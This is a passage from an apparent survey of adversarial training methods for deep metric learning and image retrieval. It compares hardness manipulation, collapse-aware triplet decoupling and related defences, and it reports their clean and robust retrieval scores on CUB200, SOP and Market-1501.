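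The choice of triplets matters as much as the attack. On CUB200, anti-collapse training on semi-hard triplets gave a clean R@1 of 20.3% and an ERS of 39.4. Training with softhard, a sampler that prefers hard positives and hard negatives, gave a higher clean R@1 of 39.4% but a lower ERS of 24.2.

### Setting the hardness directly

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, control the hardness explicitly. Their method, hardness manipulation, alters all three images until the triplet reaches a chosen target hardness $H_D$:

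$$\min_{r_a,\, r_p,\, r_n} \; \max\big(0,\; H_D - H(a+r_a,\, p+r_p,\, n+r_n)\big)^2 .$$

While the triplet's hardness is below the target $H_D$, the sign of the gradient is the same as for maximising the triplet loss, so PGD takes the same steps as the direct attack. Above the target, the gradient is zero and the attack stops. Setting $H_D$ to 2, the largest possible hardness on the unit sphere, gives ordinary min-max training, and setting it to the triplet's own hardness gives normal training.

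The table gives Zhou and Patel's results on CUB200 for several targets, starting from softhard triplets, with eight PGD steps and a margin of 0.2.

| Target hardness | Clean R@1 (%) | ERS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 29.7 |
| −0.1 | 36.8 | 33.8 |
| −0.2 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Rises during training | 38.0 | 32.4 |

The model with a target of 0 collapsed, although its ERS is close to that of the other models. Training with anti-collapse triplets also targets zero hardness but does not collapse, probably because it lowers the hardness of triplets that start above zero. Hardness manipulation leaves those triplets unchanged, so the average hardness stays above zero.

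Zero is only a rough limit on the target hardness. Zhou and Patel also used the hardness of another clean triplet as the target. With random starting triplets, semi-hard targets worked but softhard targets caused collapse, even though the average hardness of softhard triplets is below zero (−0.085) at the start of training.

In the last row, the target depends on the previous loss $\ell_{t-1}$:

$$H_D = -m \cdot \frac{\min(m,\, \ell_{t-1})}{m}.$$

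With $m = 0.2$, a loss of 0.2 or more gives a target of −0.2, and a loss of 0.05 gives −0.05. The attack is therefore weak early in training, while the network is still learning to separate classes, and stronger later. Zhou and Patel call this the linear gradual adversary. Its advantage over a fixed target of −0.1 is small, partly because the loss settles near 0.1, so the target seldom rises much above −0.1.

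They also add a term, $\lambda \max(0,\, d(a,\tilde a) - d(a,p))$, which keeps the altered anchor $\tilde a$ closer to the clean anchor than the positive is. The term improves resistance to most attacks, but Zhou and Patel note that it also makes collapse more likely.

### Altering the anchor and the candidates in turn

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* that hardness manipulation produces weak training examples because it spreads the change over all three images in the triplet. Suppose the positive and negative lie on opposite sides of the anchor, and the attack has to raise the hardness by 0.4. It can shift only the anchor by 0.2, or shift only the positive and the negative by 0.2 each. If it moves all three, each needs to shift by just 0.1, so the network trains on smaller shifts.

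The stopping rule causes this. An attack without a target would do at least as well with three images to alter as with one.

Tian and colleagues alternate between batches in which the attack alters the anchors and batches in which it alters the positives and negatives. They stop it with a measure they call collapseness, which replaces the plain averages in the hardness with weighted ones:

$$C = d_\omega(A,P) - d_\omega(A,N), \qquad w_i = \exp\big(-\lambda\,(d_i - \min_j d_j)\big).$$

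The weights favour images close to the anchor. If the positives are all 0.7 from the anchor and two negatives are 0.6 and 1.0 away, the average hardness is −0.1, which looks safe. With $\lambda = 10$, the far negative gets a weight of only 0.018, so the weighted distance to the negatives is 0.607 and $C$ is 0.093. The attack stops once $C$ reaches zero, so it would not perturb this triplet.

On CUB200, the alternating attack without a stopping rule collapsed the model to a clean R@1 of 0.8%. Altering only the anchors gave 7.8%, and altering only the positives and negatives gave 4.4%. With the collapseness rule, the three variants reached 34.9%, 34.2% and 33.8%, respectively. A rule based on ordinary hardness didn't prevent collapse. Alternation added little, since the ERS was 38.6 with it and 37.9 when the attack altered only positives and negatives.

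### Scores on the product photographs

All the models in the next table are ResNet-18s, and every attack, in training and in testing, has an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the lowest of each model's R@1 scores under embedding shift, hardest-pair misranking and greedy top-1 misranking. Tian and colleagues report the share of clean R@1 that the collapse-aware model keeps under each attack, and its value in the last column is calculated from those shares.

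| Training on SOP | PGD steps | Clean R@1 (%) | ERS | Lowest R@1 under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 62.9 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Embedding-shifted | 32 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| Embedding-shifted, clean anchor | 32 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 18.3 |
| Anti-collapse | 32 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 21.2 |
| Hardness manipulation | 32 | 46.8 | 61.6 | 37.9 |
| Collapse-aware decoupling | 16 | 48.3 | 62.4 | 39.8 |

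The defended models have almost the same clean accuracy, about 15 points below the undefended one, so the better defences don't gain their robustness by giving up more clean accuracy. Among the later methods, the largest gain comes from moving from anti-collapse triplets to hardness manipulation. The ERS rises only modestly, but the lowest R@1 nearly doubles. Collapse-aware decoupling improves on hardness manipulation only slightly, though it needs half as many steps.

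The pattern is similar on CUB200, where hardness manipulation scores 36.0 and collapse-aware decoupling scores 38.6, both with a clean R@1 of 34.9%. The comparison is fair because Tian and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ to match the clean accuracy of hardness manipulation.

They also propose replacing the ERS with the Adversarial Resistance Score, which measures how far each attack falls short of its goal. It sensibly leaves out the embedding-shift distance. It also leaves out targeted mismatch, on the grounds that this attack uses cosine similarity and the models use Euclidean distance. That reason is weak for unit vectors, and dropping the attack removes one of the few tests that can reveal collapse. Because the new score compares R@1 under attack with clean R@1, a model that falls from 10% to 9% would get 90 for that attack.

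### Softening the attack in person re-identification

Researchers usually train person re-identification models with a classifier on top of the embedding, then discard the classifier. In 2025 work on this task, Yuhang Zhou and colleagues show that discarding it can reduce robustness. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on clean images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

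They therefore use the furthest-negative attack of Bouniot and colleagues, which acts on the embedding. On Market-1501, a model trained against PGD on the class scores had an mAP of 36.3% under the self metric attack, compared with 45.4% for one trained against the furthest-negative attack. Under the furthest-negative attack, mAP was 26.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

Pulling every image towards the most distant person is about the hardest attack a batch allows, so it should risk collapse according to the argument about hardness. The classification loss probably prevents this, since a network that maps everyone to one point can't tell the training identities apart.

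The method also softens the attacked image $\hat x$ by mixing it with the clean image $x$:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + (1-\omega)\,\gamma\,(\hat x - x),$$

with a random $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and a fixed $\gamma \ge 1$. The size of the change then varies from image to image, and it can exceed the original budget. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, an $\omega$ of 0.3 makes the change 1.4 times as large. The label changes too, and gives part of its weight to the distant person whom the attack aimed at.

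Softening raised R@1 under the furthest-negative attack from 52.3% to 54.5%. Clean R@1 stayed at about 88%, compared with 92.0% for the undefended model. The full method, which adds generated training images and two other training techniques, reached 55.2% under the same attack. Each result is the best of three runs, so gains of 2 or 3 points could be partly luck.

### Keeping clean accuracy

Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2022), in *Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples*, use attacked images mainly to improve clean retrieval. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal activations with statistics from the training images, and attacked images have different statistics from clean ones. Singh and colleagues therefore give the attacked images their own normalisation layers and drop those layers after training.

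Their inner attack takes one step and pulls an image towards several images $x_j$ of other classes at once:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x_j)\| .$$

The aim is to place training examples where several classes overlap. On CUB200, training with a combination of one-target and five-target attacks raised clean R@1 to 65.8%, from 62.8% with normal training. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 61.7%. On SOP, the combined attacks raised it by only 0.6 points.

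They also report large gains in robustness, but their test attack pulls each query towards a single target and seems weak. The attack left the undefended SOP model with an R@1 of 54.6%, while Panum and colleagues' undefended models kept less than 1% at the same nominal budget of 0.01.

Kira and colleagues start from the pretrained place-recognition models that their own attack had defeated at 1/255. For an attacked query $x'$, their training loss is

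$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_{\text{rank}}\, L_{\text{rank}}(f_\theta(x')) + \lambda_{\text{anc}}\, \|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the model's original loss on clean images, and the second penalises an attacked query whose positive ranks behind any of five nearby negatives. The third, the anchor term, keeps the attacked query close to where the frozen original model $f_0$ places the clean one. This "anchor" is a fixed embedding, unrelated to the anchor of a triplet. Collapse would make this term large, because the original embeddings are spread out and no single point is close to all of them.

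The first epoch has no attacks. Over the next five, the attack budget rises from a tenth of its final value to the full value. Training stops if the ten nearest neighbours of a fixed set of images overlap too little, on average, with their neighbours under the original model.

Before the experiments, Kira and colleagues set a maximum loss of 5 points of clean R@1 on the validation set. Within that limit, ordinary adversarial training with the same inner attack produced no usable model, while their method kept an R@1 of 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. Ordinary adversarial training did better only when it lost about three times as much clean accuracy.

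The advantage depends on the budget. At 2/255, the two methods were about equally robust on the test sets, and the anchored models had about ten points more clean R@1. At 4/255, ordinary adversarial training was 6 to 9 points more robust. The loss in clean R@1 also grew when conditions differed strongly from the training data, to as much as 24 points on two test sets.

### Training attacks and test attacks

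The attack used in adversarial training needs a cap on hardness, because the network must still be able to learn from the attacked examples. Maximising hardness without limit collapses the model in training, though it is reasonable in a test, where the attack should do as much damage as possible.

More steps also matter less in training than in testing, and they can lower clean R@1, whereas in testing they only add computing time. Going from 8 to 32 steps in hardness manipulation on SOP raised the ERS only from 61.2 to 61.6 and lowered clean R@1 from 48.3% to 46.8%. On CUB200, the ERS rose from 33.5 to 36.0 and clean R@1 fell by 2.3 points.

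The training and test attacks can also use different guides. Kira and colleagues train against the positive farthest from the query. Defending the nearest positive would be enough, since a query is correct if any positive ranks first, but the loss would then vanish for most queries and they would stop contributing to training. In a test, an attack aimed only at the farthest positive may meet its objective while a nearer positive still ranks first, so the test attack has to target the nearest one.

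On this evidence, a sensible choice for training on triplets is a PGD attack that targets hardness, caps it below the point of collapse, starts weak and takes around eight steps. Testing should remove the cap and include objectives not used in training.
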